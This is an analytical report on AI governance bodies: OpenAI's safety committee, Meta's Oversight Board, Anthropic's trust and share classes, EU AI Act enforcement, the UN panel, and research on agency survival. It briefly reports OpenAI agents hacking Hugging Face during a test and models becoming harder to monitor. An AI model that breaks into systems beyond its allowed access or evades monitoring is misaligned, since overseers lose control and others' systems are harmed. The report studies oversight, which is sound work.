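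The committee has gained expertise, at least. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, joined the committee and the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, said that he would only observe the company's board, without a vote. This appears to meet the attorneys general's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about a month before the deadline. (Christiano also advises the US institute. He will stay out of its OpenAI business and all its model evaluations, which costs that small institute some expertise.)

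Christiano seems unlikely to approve releases automatically. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee should disclose when it has delayed a model and why, leaving out details that could help an attacker.

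The committee also needs employees to tell it what management might not. Later in 2026 three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed to the committee after OpenAI dismissed them. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating, and their letter alone cannot establish whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. But if employees are afraid, the committee's part-time directors will hear less from them, even with a right to information.

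The committee has not yet publicly faced a conflict like the one in November 2023, but in some ways it would be in a better position than the old board. Delaying one model is a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees would probably find it easier to accept. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of them signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. An attorney general could also go to court if OpenAI ignored the committee.

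However, the company still depends on investors, and OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would make a long delay more expensive. The attorneys general's terms named Kolter as the first chair but did not set how long he would serve. The nonprofit's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company, could therefore probably replace him with someone more accommodating without changing the committee's authority.

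## Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike OpenAI, which accepted its strongest constraints because two attorneys general insisted on them, Meta and Anthropic each gave up some authority without a regulator's order. Meta created an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, and Anthropic gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to choose most of its directors. Meta's board has overruled management many times, mostly on small questions. Anthropic's trust could affect much larger ones, but there is no public evidence that it has ever made management do something management opposed.

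### How Meta pays for its board

Meta, then called Facebook, published the Oversight Board's charter in September 2019, and the board issued its first rulings in January 2021. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back what it has paid in. Its first contribution was $130 million. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board's co-chairs have since joined the managers of the separate company that the trust funds, which gives them a say in its budget.

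Meta's influence over the Oversight Board's membership was greatest at the start. It appointed the trustees and the first co-chairs, then chose the other initial members with those co-chairs. Since then, a committee of the board has selected new members, and the trustees formally appoint them for three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

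Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board must all agree to change the charter, so Meta cannot rewrite the board's powers alone. Google had no such limit with its 2019 council, which it could close by editing a blog post.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

The Oversight Board chooses its cases from user appeals and referrals by Meta, then decides whether each post should stay up. Under the charter, Meta must carry out that decision unless doing so could break the law, but it has to treat identical posts the same way only where it judges this feasible. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but need not adopt (Quartz, 2026).

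Meta used that freedom in a 2023 case about Cambodia. The prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video, and Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

On manipulated media, the board's advice has mattered more than its orders. In February 2024 it let Meta leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, because Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had not said. The board called the rule incoherent and urged Meta to label altered media more widely. That April, Meta announced labels for a much broader range of AI-generated images, video and audio, and credited the board's criticism. (Meta had already been working on labels, so it may not have needed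 much persuading.)

Two later cases concerned deepfakes. In July 2024 the board ruled on AI-generated nude images of two public figures, one Indian and one American. Meta had removed the American woman's image, but it took down the Indian woman's only after the board selected the case. In June 2025 the board ruled that Meta should have removed a deepfake of Ronaldo Nazário, a retired Brazilian footballer, endorsing an online game, and warned that the company was probably missing many similar scams.

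The Indian case helps to explain why the board's record of overturning Meta's decisions is less impressive than it looks. In 2023 the board issued more than 50 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. Many of these were short rulings on posts where Meta had already admitted a mistake after the board asked about it. Such rulings help the person who posted, but they do not show that the board prevailed over managers who disagreed with it. The board also hears very few of the hundreds of thousands of appeals it can receive in a year.

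The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations by the time of its 2024 annual report, and it counted 74% as implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, work the company already did. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75%. That probably overstates the board's influence, because work in progress may never be finished and work Meta was already doing did not result from the board's recommendations.

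Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In an appendix for the same half-year, Meta listed 89 of them by status. It marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and said it would give no further updates on the other two. Meta may have finished many of the others earlier, so these 89 are not a fair sample, but a good deal of what the board had asked for was still unfinished.

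### What Meta kept for itself

The board deals with AI mainly when somebody posts AI-generated content on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or when Meta's software wrongly removes a post. It cannot order changes to the algorithms that decide what users see, and it has no say over when Meta releases an AI model. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The board could not order Meta to change those guidelines.

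The board also generally could not review account suspensions unless Meta referred a case, although many users complained about suspensions. The board planned to pilot such reviews in 2026 and expected Meta to refer the first case that January, according to Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Plans 2026 Pilot*.

Meta also does not need the board's consent to change the rules that the board interprets when it decides cases about single posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its policy on hateful speech. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

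### Funding through 2028, and perhaps no further

On 28 May 2026 the Oversight Board announced that Meta had committed enough additional money to keep the board running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, board co-chair Carozza wrote that the money would go into the irrevocable trust and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases.

The announcement did not give the amount, which was reportedly $13 million. Meta had promised in 2024 to provide at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz. At that rate, $13 million would last about five months, though it adds to whatever the trust already holds. Meta had cut the board's funding earlier in 2026 and planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. The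 new money may not change any plan to stop funding the board after 2028.

The members can therefore count on the money already in the trust, but they know that Meta will decide whether the board exists in 2029. Particle.news reports that the board has held early talks with other technology companies. Funding from a second company would make the board less dependent on Meta.

### How Anthropic's trust got its board seats

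The main power of Anthropic's trust is to choose directors, who oversee the executives. It does not rule on individual decisions. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. The trust would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic met certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Some of the milestones were for fundraising, and Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years whether or not the company met them.

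The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. The trust appears to have gained its majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by late October.

That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force normally let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For at least five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its appointees held only half the seats. Nothing public suggests that anyone stopped the trustees from filling the seat.

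Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and first sold shares to the public that November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describe five classes of share. Only Classes A and N carry a financial interest.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
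| A | The public and the founders, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
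| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of most directors |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which would not weaken this control. It ends only when the number of the seven founders remaining in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any new shareholder trying to take over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

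The founders' share protects the trust from impatient investors, who cannot outvote the founders. It offers the trust no protection from the founders themselves.

### The fourth seat

The trust's majority depends on a seat that it does not fully control. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat of the trust's four, and send the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If employees sided with the committee, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats.

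Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. That power allowed an executive to join the committee that can challenge one of the trust's choices.

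Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Giving employees the deciding vote has some merit, since they know the company well and many joined because they worry about AI's risks. But OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, when a sale of their shares was at stake. Anthropic's staff could face a similar choice if the trust wanted a director who favoured slowing down.

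### Who the trustees are, and who can change their powers

Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. This removes the most obvious reason to put the share price first, although a trustee could presumably still own a fund that invests in the company.

The ban also does not stop trustees from going to work for Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He may have been entirely independent as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A waiting period of a few years would reduce that problem.

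In October the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chaired it. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors, so management cannot replace them at will. However, the founders helped select the first trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair given the trustees' public records, although those without a technical background can hire or consult people who have one.

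For three years, outsiders could not read the rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not explained how. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque. Anthropic partly addressed the complaint by publishing the trust agreement with its filing.

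The trust has no end date, but others can amend its powers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls any change "wickedly tricky" because several parties would have to agree. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's conclusion. Outside investors would find it extremely hard to weaken the trust, but the founders start with 50.1% of the general vote and have close ties to the employees whose support they might need.

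Enforcing the trust is also difficult for outsiders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that shareholders can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, 10% of the whole company would be worth $150 billion, though the threshold is somewhat lower because some shares do not count. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. If all three ignored a breach, a member of the public could do very little about it, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general.

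### Has either body forced a decision that management opposed?

Meta's Oversight Board has overruled management. In January 2021 it ordered Facebook to restore a French post that promoted an unproven treatment for COVID-19. Facebook had argued that the post could lead to imminent harm. It restored the post but rejected the board's recommendation to use milder measures against similar misinformation. Management therefore complied while still disagreeing with the board's reasoning, which is clear evidence that the board exercised authority.

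The board's best-known case, on Donald Trump, is less straightforward. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set a two-year suspension in June. The board had made management take back a decision that management seemed eager to hand over. The board also ruled without full information, because Facebook had declined to answer several of its questions.

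Meta has carried out the Oversight Board's rulings on cases, according to Particle.news's summary of an impact report. But no ruling on a single post has cost Meta much money, so it is unclear whether the company would comply with one that did.

No public record shows Anthropic's trust removing a director over a disagreement with management, or the directors it chose blocking a model that executives wanted to release. By contrast, OpenAI's committee made two formal requests for a delay, which its chair described in court. The lack of a similar record does not prove that Anthropic's trust has been passive. Directors might talk executives out of a plan in a private meeting, and executives might drop a plan because they expect the directors to object.

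The trust's formal role in releases is small. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Sharma reports that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little risk because other companies' AI is dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the company's risk report.

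That approval is the trust's most direct check on a release, and it applies to an argument that would tempt a company racing its competitors. The check would be easier to judge if Anthropic disclosed each request for approval and the trustees' reply. The trust already writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's annual report on its public mission, which would be a natural place for these disclosures.

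A real conflict could be very expensive. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Sharma suggests that boards calculate in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, so that directors do not discover during a crisis that they cannot afford to use their authority.

### Too weak, or too hard to remove?

Critics of both bodies argue that their remits are too narrow. Meta's board can restore a post but cannot change the system that decides how many people see it, and Anthropic's trustees can choose directors but usually cannot stop a release by themselves. The best reply is that companies seldom agree to more. Alphabet refused every version of DeepMind's plan for independence, and Meta might never have accepted binding rulings on its products. A narrow power that a company respects is more useful than a broad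 one that is only proposed. But in five years, Meta's board has added little to its remit beyond Threads and a pilot on accounts.

The objection that insiders can change the rules applies more to Anthropic than to Meta. Anthropic's founders are the people most likely to want a change and the best placed to get it. In its filing, the company defends its arrangements as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and a trust that nobody could amend might entrench a mistake for decades. But requiring a court or a public official to approve major amendments would keep most of the flexibility.

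The more serious weakness of Meta's board is that it depends on Meta for money. Its defenders can fairly ask who else would pay, since few people would want a government to fund a body that rules on political speech. But Meta could give the board's trust a permanent endowment instead of adding money every few years. It has not done so, and its recent cuts suggest that it wants to keep control over the board's funding.

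Some also argue that such bodies can be too strong. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried, a critic, complained to Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them. He thought OpenAI's old structure repeated the mistake.

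Fried is right that a guardian who is hard to remove can do harm, including to people who may have had no part in the decision. But the case also suggests that owners can get what they want without removing the guardian. In 2022 Unilever sold its Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local licensee despite the independent board's objections, and the licensee could keep selling the ice cream there.

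## The European AI Act's authorities and the UN scientific panel

Meta and Anthropic each chose how much authority to give away and when, but in the European Union legislators made those choices for a whole set of oversight bodies. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, lists the required bodies and their powers, and sets dates for most of them. The National AI Advisory Committee in Washington also has a basis in law, but Congress never set a deadline for appointing its members. The EU's main enforcement body in Brussels got its powers on the planned day, but most national governments were late in naming their own authorities.

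### What the AI Act requires, and by when

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. National authorities supervise AI systems built for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Three other bodies give advice.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it can do | Date in the Act |
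|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their developers | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advise the Commission and help national authorities to cooperate | Rules on governance apply from 2 August 2025 |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Advise the AI Office and formally alert it to a dangerous general-purpose model | Rules on governance apply from 2 August 2025 |
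| Advisory forum | Businesses, campaign groups and academics | Advise the Commission and the AI Board | Rules on governance apply from 2 August 2025, with at least two meetings a year |
| Market surveillance authorities | National regulators | Obtain documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties | Governments name them by 2 August 2025 |
| Notifying authorities | National regulators or ministries | Approve and monitor the organisations that certify some high-risk systems | Governments name them by 2 August 2025 |

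The AI Office has much stronger powers than the British or American institutes. The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Board was the quickest of the advisory bodies to start work. It was already meeting in September 2024 and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Its members are existing government officials, so it didn't need a public search for candidates.

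The advisory forum first met on 19 June 2026, more than ten months after the governance rules began to apply. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members elected two co-chairs and adopted rules of procedure only at their second meeting, on 16 November. Two meetings in 2026 satisfy the Act's minimum, but the forum probably started too late to influence that year's biggest decision about the Act, to postpone many of its rules.

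### How many governments were late

The AI Act gave all 27 member states the same duty and deadline, making it a rare case where the number of stalled oversight bodies can be counted.

Most governments missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, found most of them behind schedule a week before it. Euronews (2025) reported that six weeks after the deadline, the Commission had published contacts for only seven countries. By April 2026 the list in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had grown to eight, and three of those countries' decisions still awaited final adoption.

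That list probably understates progress because it shows only each country's single point of contact, the authority that deals with the Commission and with other countries' regulators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, keeps a separate tracker of national laws. In June 2026 the institute counted nine governments that had designated both kinds of authority, 12 that had got part of the way and six that had designated neither.

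Only five countries appeared both on the Commission's list and among the tracker's nine. The Commission's list had no entry for Denmark or Finland, for example, although Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026. It included Spain, which the tracker rated as incomplete because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law.

Progress looked much better by September. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) catalogued 72 bodies across the EU and three neighbouring countries, and classed Bulgaria as the only EU member whose arrangements were still undefined. However, this count seems high because it includes Austria's AI service desk and Belgium's telecoms regulator, which the June tracker described as likely authorities that nobody had yet appointed. The number of governments that had completed the legal appointments by late 2026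 was therefore probably above nine but well below 26.

Denmark is hard to classify. According to the tracker, a Danish law named the country's authorities on the day of the deadline. But a year later, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. Both could be right if the 2025 law did not cover the transparency rules that had just taken effect.

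One reason for the delays is that many governments needed a new national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, the Dutch government published a draft in April, and the lower house of Poland's parliament passed a bill in June that would create an entirely new commission. By contrast, all 27 governments had identified the authorities that protect fundamental rights, a separate requirement with a deadline of November 2024. This mostly meant listing existing bodies, such as ombudsmen and data protection regulators. Governments seem to have found that easier than deciding who would get new powers.

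### Ireland's 15 authorities and its new AI Office

Ireland was one of the faster countries, but its experience shows that designating an authority can mean little in practice. In September 2025, six weeks after the deadline, the government announced that it had designated 15 existing bodies to check whether businesses follow the Act. According to Euronews, the government said Ireland was among the few member states fully ready to enforce the rules.

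The 15 bodies had no central coordinator, and the enterprise minister served as the single point of contact. The government planned to create an AI Office of Ireland by 2 August 2026 to take over that role. Ireland's president signed the necessary law on 21 July, according to The Avondhu's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). In early August the government appointed Paul Byrne as the office's first chief executive. On 5 August, The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointment of its chair and board.

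The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, said that the new law, which also created a coordinator, gave the authorities "the investigative and sanctions tools they need", according to Offaly Independent's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). This suggests that the 15 bodies lacked some of those tools in September 2025, when the government described itself as fully ready. A count of designated authorities would therefore have listed Ireland as complete about ten months too early.

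Byrne came from the Medical Council, which regulates Ireland's doctors, and had earlier worked for the regulators of utilities and of other health professions. That experience is good preparation for an office that has to coordinate 15 regulators. Inspecting AI systems also requires engineers, whom the office or the regulators will have to find.

The Irish office is an independent statutory body, so a minister cannot quietly drop it the way Australia's minister dropped that country's advisory body. But its reach is narrower than its name suggests. An Irish minister pointed out that Ireland hosts many of the leading AI developers, but the AI Office in Brussels supervises their general-purpose models.

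The European deadline appears to have influenced the Irish government. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. Ireland had its office's leaders in place within days of that deadline, even though the EU had already postponed the rules.

### Naming an authority and staffing it

A government names an authority by passing a law or decree and notifying the Commission. The Act separately requires the authority to be independent and to have adequate money, people and equipment, and governments must report to the Commission on those resources every two years. Outsiders can quickly check whether a government has named an authority, but the Act gives no number of inspectors or sum of money for judging whether its resources are adequate.

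A government can therefore meet the deadline by giving the work to its telecoms regulator without hiring anyone. This can be a reasonable start, because an existing regulator already has lawyers, offices and experience of inspecting companies. About two-thirds of the countries in Cabas Arráiz's database spread the work among existing regulators. But a regulator that has spent decades on phone networks may have nobody who can examine the source code that the Act entitles it to see.

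If a government names no authority, the Commission can start an infringement procedure. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a formal opinion and then take the government to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission uses this procedure often. In September 2026 it sent letters of formal notice to 18 countries over a single set of electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). It does not appear to have announced any infringement procedures over missing AI authorities.

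The procedure is also slow. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly without national legislation, so the court can generally fine a government only if it loses a case and then ignores the ruling. By contrast, the court can impose a fine in its first judgment when a government fails to write an EU directive into national law. A government that missed the AI Act's 2025 deadline could go years before it had to pay anything.

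Infringement cases are even less useful when an authority exists but has too few staff. The Commission would have to prove that the resources were inadequate, and the government could point to staffing at the Commission's own AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers were about to begin. Britain's institute, which has no power to demand anything, has more than 100 technical staff.

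### What the EU postponed

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026 through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744:

- **February 2025:** The Act banned eight practices, including social scoring and the use of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out.
- **August 2025:** Developers of general-purpose models became subject to the Act's obligations, but the AI Office could not yet enforce them.
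- **August 2026:** The AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content began to apply.
- **December 2026:** A ninth ban took effect, on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. The amending law had added it, and EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported its start on 2 December.
- **December 2027:** Most of the rules for high-risk systems will apply, 16 months later than the EU first planned, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

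When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, it cited the slow naming of national authorities and a lack of technical standards. Governments that missed the deadline for naming authorities had therefore helped make the case for postponing the next deadline. The delay also made their lateness matter less, because those rules are a large part of what national authorities will enforce.

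Even so, the EU had to pass a law in public to move the date, and the new date is equally binding. The same law added a ban and kept August 2026 as the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

### Letters to more than 30 companies, but no known fine

The AI Office has information rights, and it used them within weeks of gaining its new powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

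Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Even if the answers show that the incidents changed the companies' behaviour, they would not prove that the Commission caused any change.

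As of late November 2026, no authority was publicly known to have opened a formal case or imposed a fine under the Act, though national authorities may have begun investigations without announcing them. An open letter from three campaign groups, whose supporters included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, was still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

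Less than four months of enforcement is too short to call this a failure. After the EU's data protection law began to apply in May 2018, a national regulator took about eight months to impose the first large fine, on Google. The AI Office also needs a company's answers before it can decide whether the company has broken the rules.

The AI Office's shortage of staff is a better reason for concern. By October 2026 its safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The signatories of the open letter argued that the EU needs people who can check what companies declare about their own models, because those declarations largely determine which companies face the strictest obligations.

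The Act may also not fully cover models before their release. In July 2026, a few weeks before the AI Office's powers began, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. According to the same New York Times report, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made the case difficult for enforcers. But Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It will be unclear how far that power extends until the AI Office asks to examine an unreleased model and the developer objects.

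### A UN panel that started on time

The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI much faster. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, about ten months after the resolution and in time for a meeting of governments on AI in Geneva that month. By contrast, the EU's advisory forum first met almost two years after the AI Act entered into force.

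The UN panel could start quickly partly because no government or company had to give anything up. It cannot demand documents, test a model or require anyone to answer its findings. The panel's lack of power cannot be the whole explanation, since the EU's forum is also purely advisory. The panel also had an event to prepare for, and missing it would have embarrassed the UN in front of its members, but the AI Act set no date for the forum's first meeting.

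Judged by the six steps, the panel is operational for a fairly modest task. Its job is to assess scientific evidence about AI, much of which is public, so it can work without the access to unreleased models that a testing institute needs. It will struggle when the most important evidence is inside a company, as with Anthropic's data on how AI speeds up the company's research.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended a council of 40 member states that would approve the panel's experts and could amend their annual report by a two-thirds majority. They argued that governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved. The UN instead chose 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. This protects the report from diplomats who might want to remove an inconvenient finding, but it also means no government has to defend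 the report.

The preliminary report could still influence policy through its definitions. Laws often borrow wording from international bodies, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design them. He fears that governments will copy this omission into their rules. His criticism of the wording is fair, but the effect may be smaller than he suggests, because a law can define AI without mentioning developers and still make them liable. The report also attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

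### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The panel's independence came into question in September 2026. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation.

A tie to a donor is a weaker conflict of interest than a job at an AI company, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. But a researcher whose next grant depends on a donor has some reason to avoid conclusions that would hurt the donor's investments, and readers cannot easily tell whether this happened. The AI Office can fine a company even if the company doubts its impartiality, but the UN panel has no powers and depends on being believed. It therefore needs to be especially careful about such ties.

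An early draft of the founding resolution, from March 2025, required experts to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Morse and colleagues wanted to go further and exclude anyone with continuing direct ties, or significant indirect ones, to industry or government. Even that rule might not have prevented this dispute. They said it would cover current employees and people who earn significant sums as consultants, which would not include a university researcher with a grant from a charitable foundation.

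A small number of wealthy donors pay for much of the independent research on AI safety, so a broader ban that excluded everyone they have supported would remove many of the people who know the subject best. It would be better to print each member's funding beside their name in the panel's reports and keep members from drafting the passages that assess a company their donors have financed.

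## What studies of agencies and companies found about survival and real independence

Nobody appears to have followed a large sample of AI oversight bodies from creation to closure, but political scientists have done this for hundreds of government agencies and international organisations. Other researchers have compared what regulators and companies promise on paper with what they do.

### How often American agencies close

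In a 1976 book, Herbert Kaufman tested scholars' long-held belief that government agencies almost never die. He compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. His study covered 421 agencies. Of those that existed in 1923, 27 (about 15%) had closed by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that this method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as one that President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1934 and closed in 1943.

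Lewis used the official directory of the US government to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed (59%, although the article gives 62%). Congress or the president often moved a closed agency's work and staff elsewhere, so the government gave up the work much less often than it closed agencies.

Lewis then estimated what changed an agency's risk of closing in a given year, if it had survived until then. Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action, after allowing for war, unemployment, party control and several other factors. The risk was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It more than tripled when control of both Congress and the White House passed from one party to the other. Having a separate line in the federal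 budget, which Lewis used as a measure of size, made little difference.

The finding about statutes is the most useful one for AI, but it may not fully apply. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, which include many AI oversight bodies. These are probably easier to close, since they have no inspections or payments for anyone to take over. The American figures may also overstate how well a statute protects a body in Britain, where the government usually controls the House of Commons and can repeal a law more easily. In the United States, Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

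### The dangerous early years

The economist Anthony Downs argued in the 1960s that agencies become safer with age because they build up supporters who will defend them. If so, an agency's risk of being abolished should fall from the start.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected a different pattern, in which the risk of an agency being closed starts low, rises as bad news arrives, and falls again once the worst agencies have gone. Politicians seldom learn much about a new agency until something goes wrong, such as a scandal or an accident. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, they have reason to wait for more evidence.

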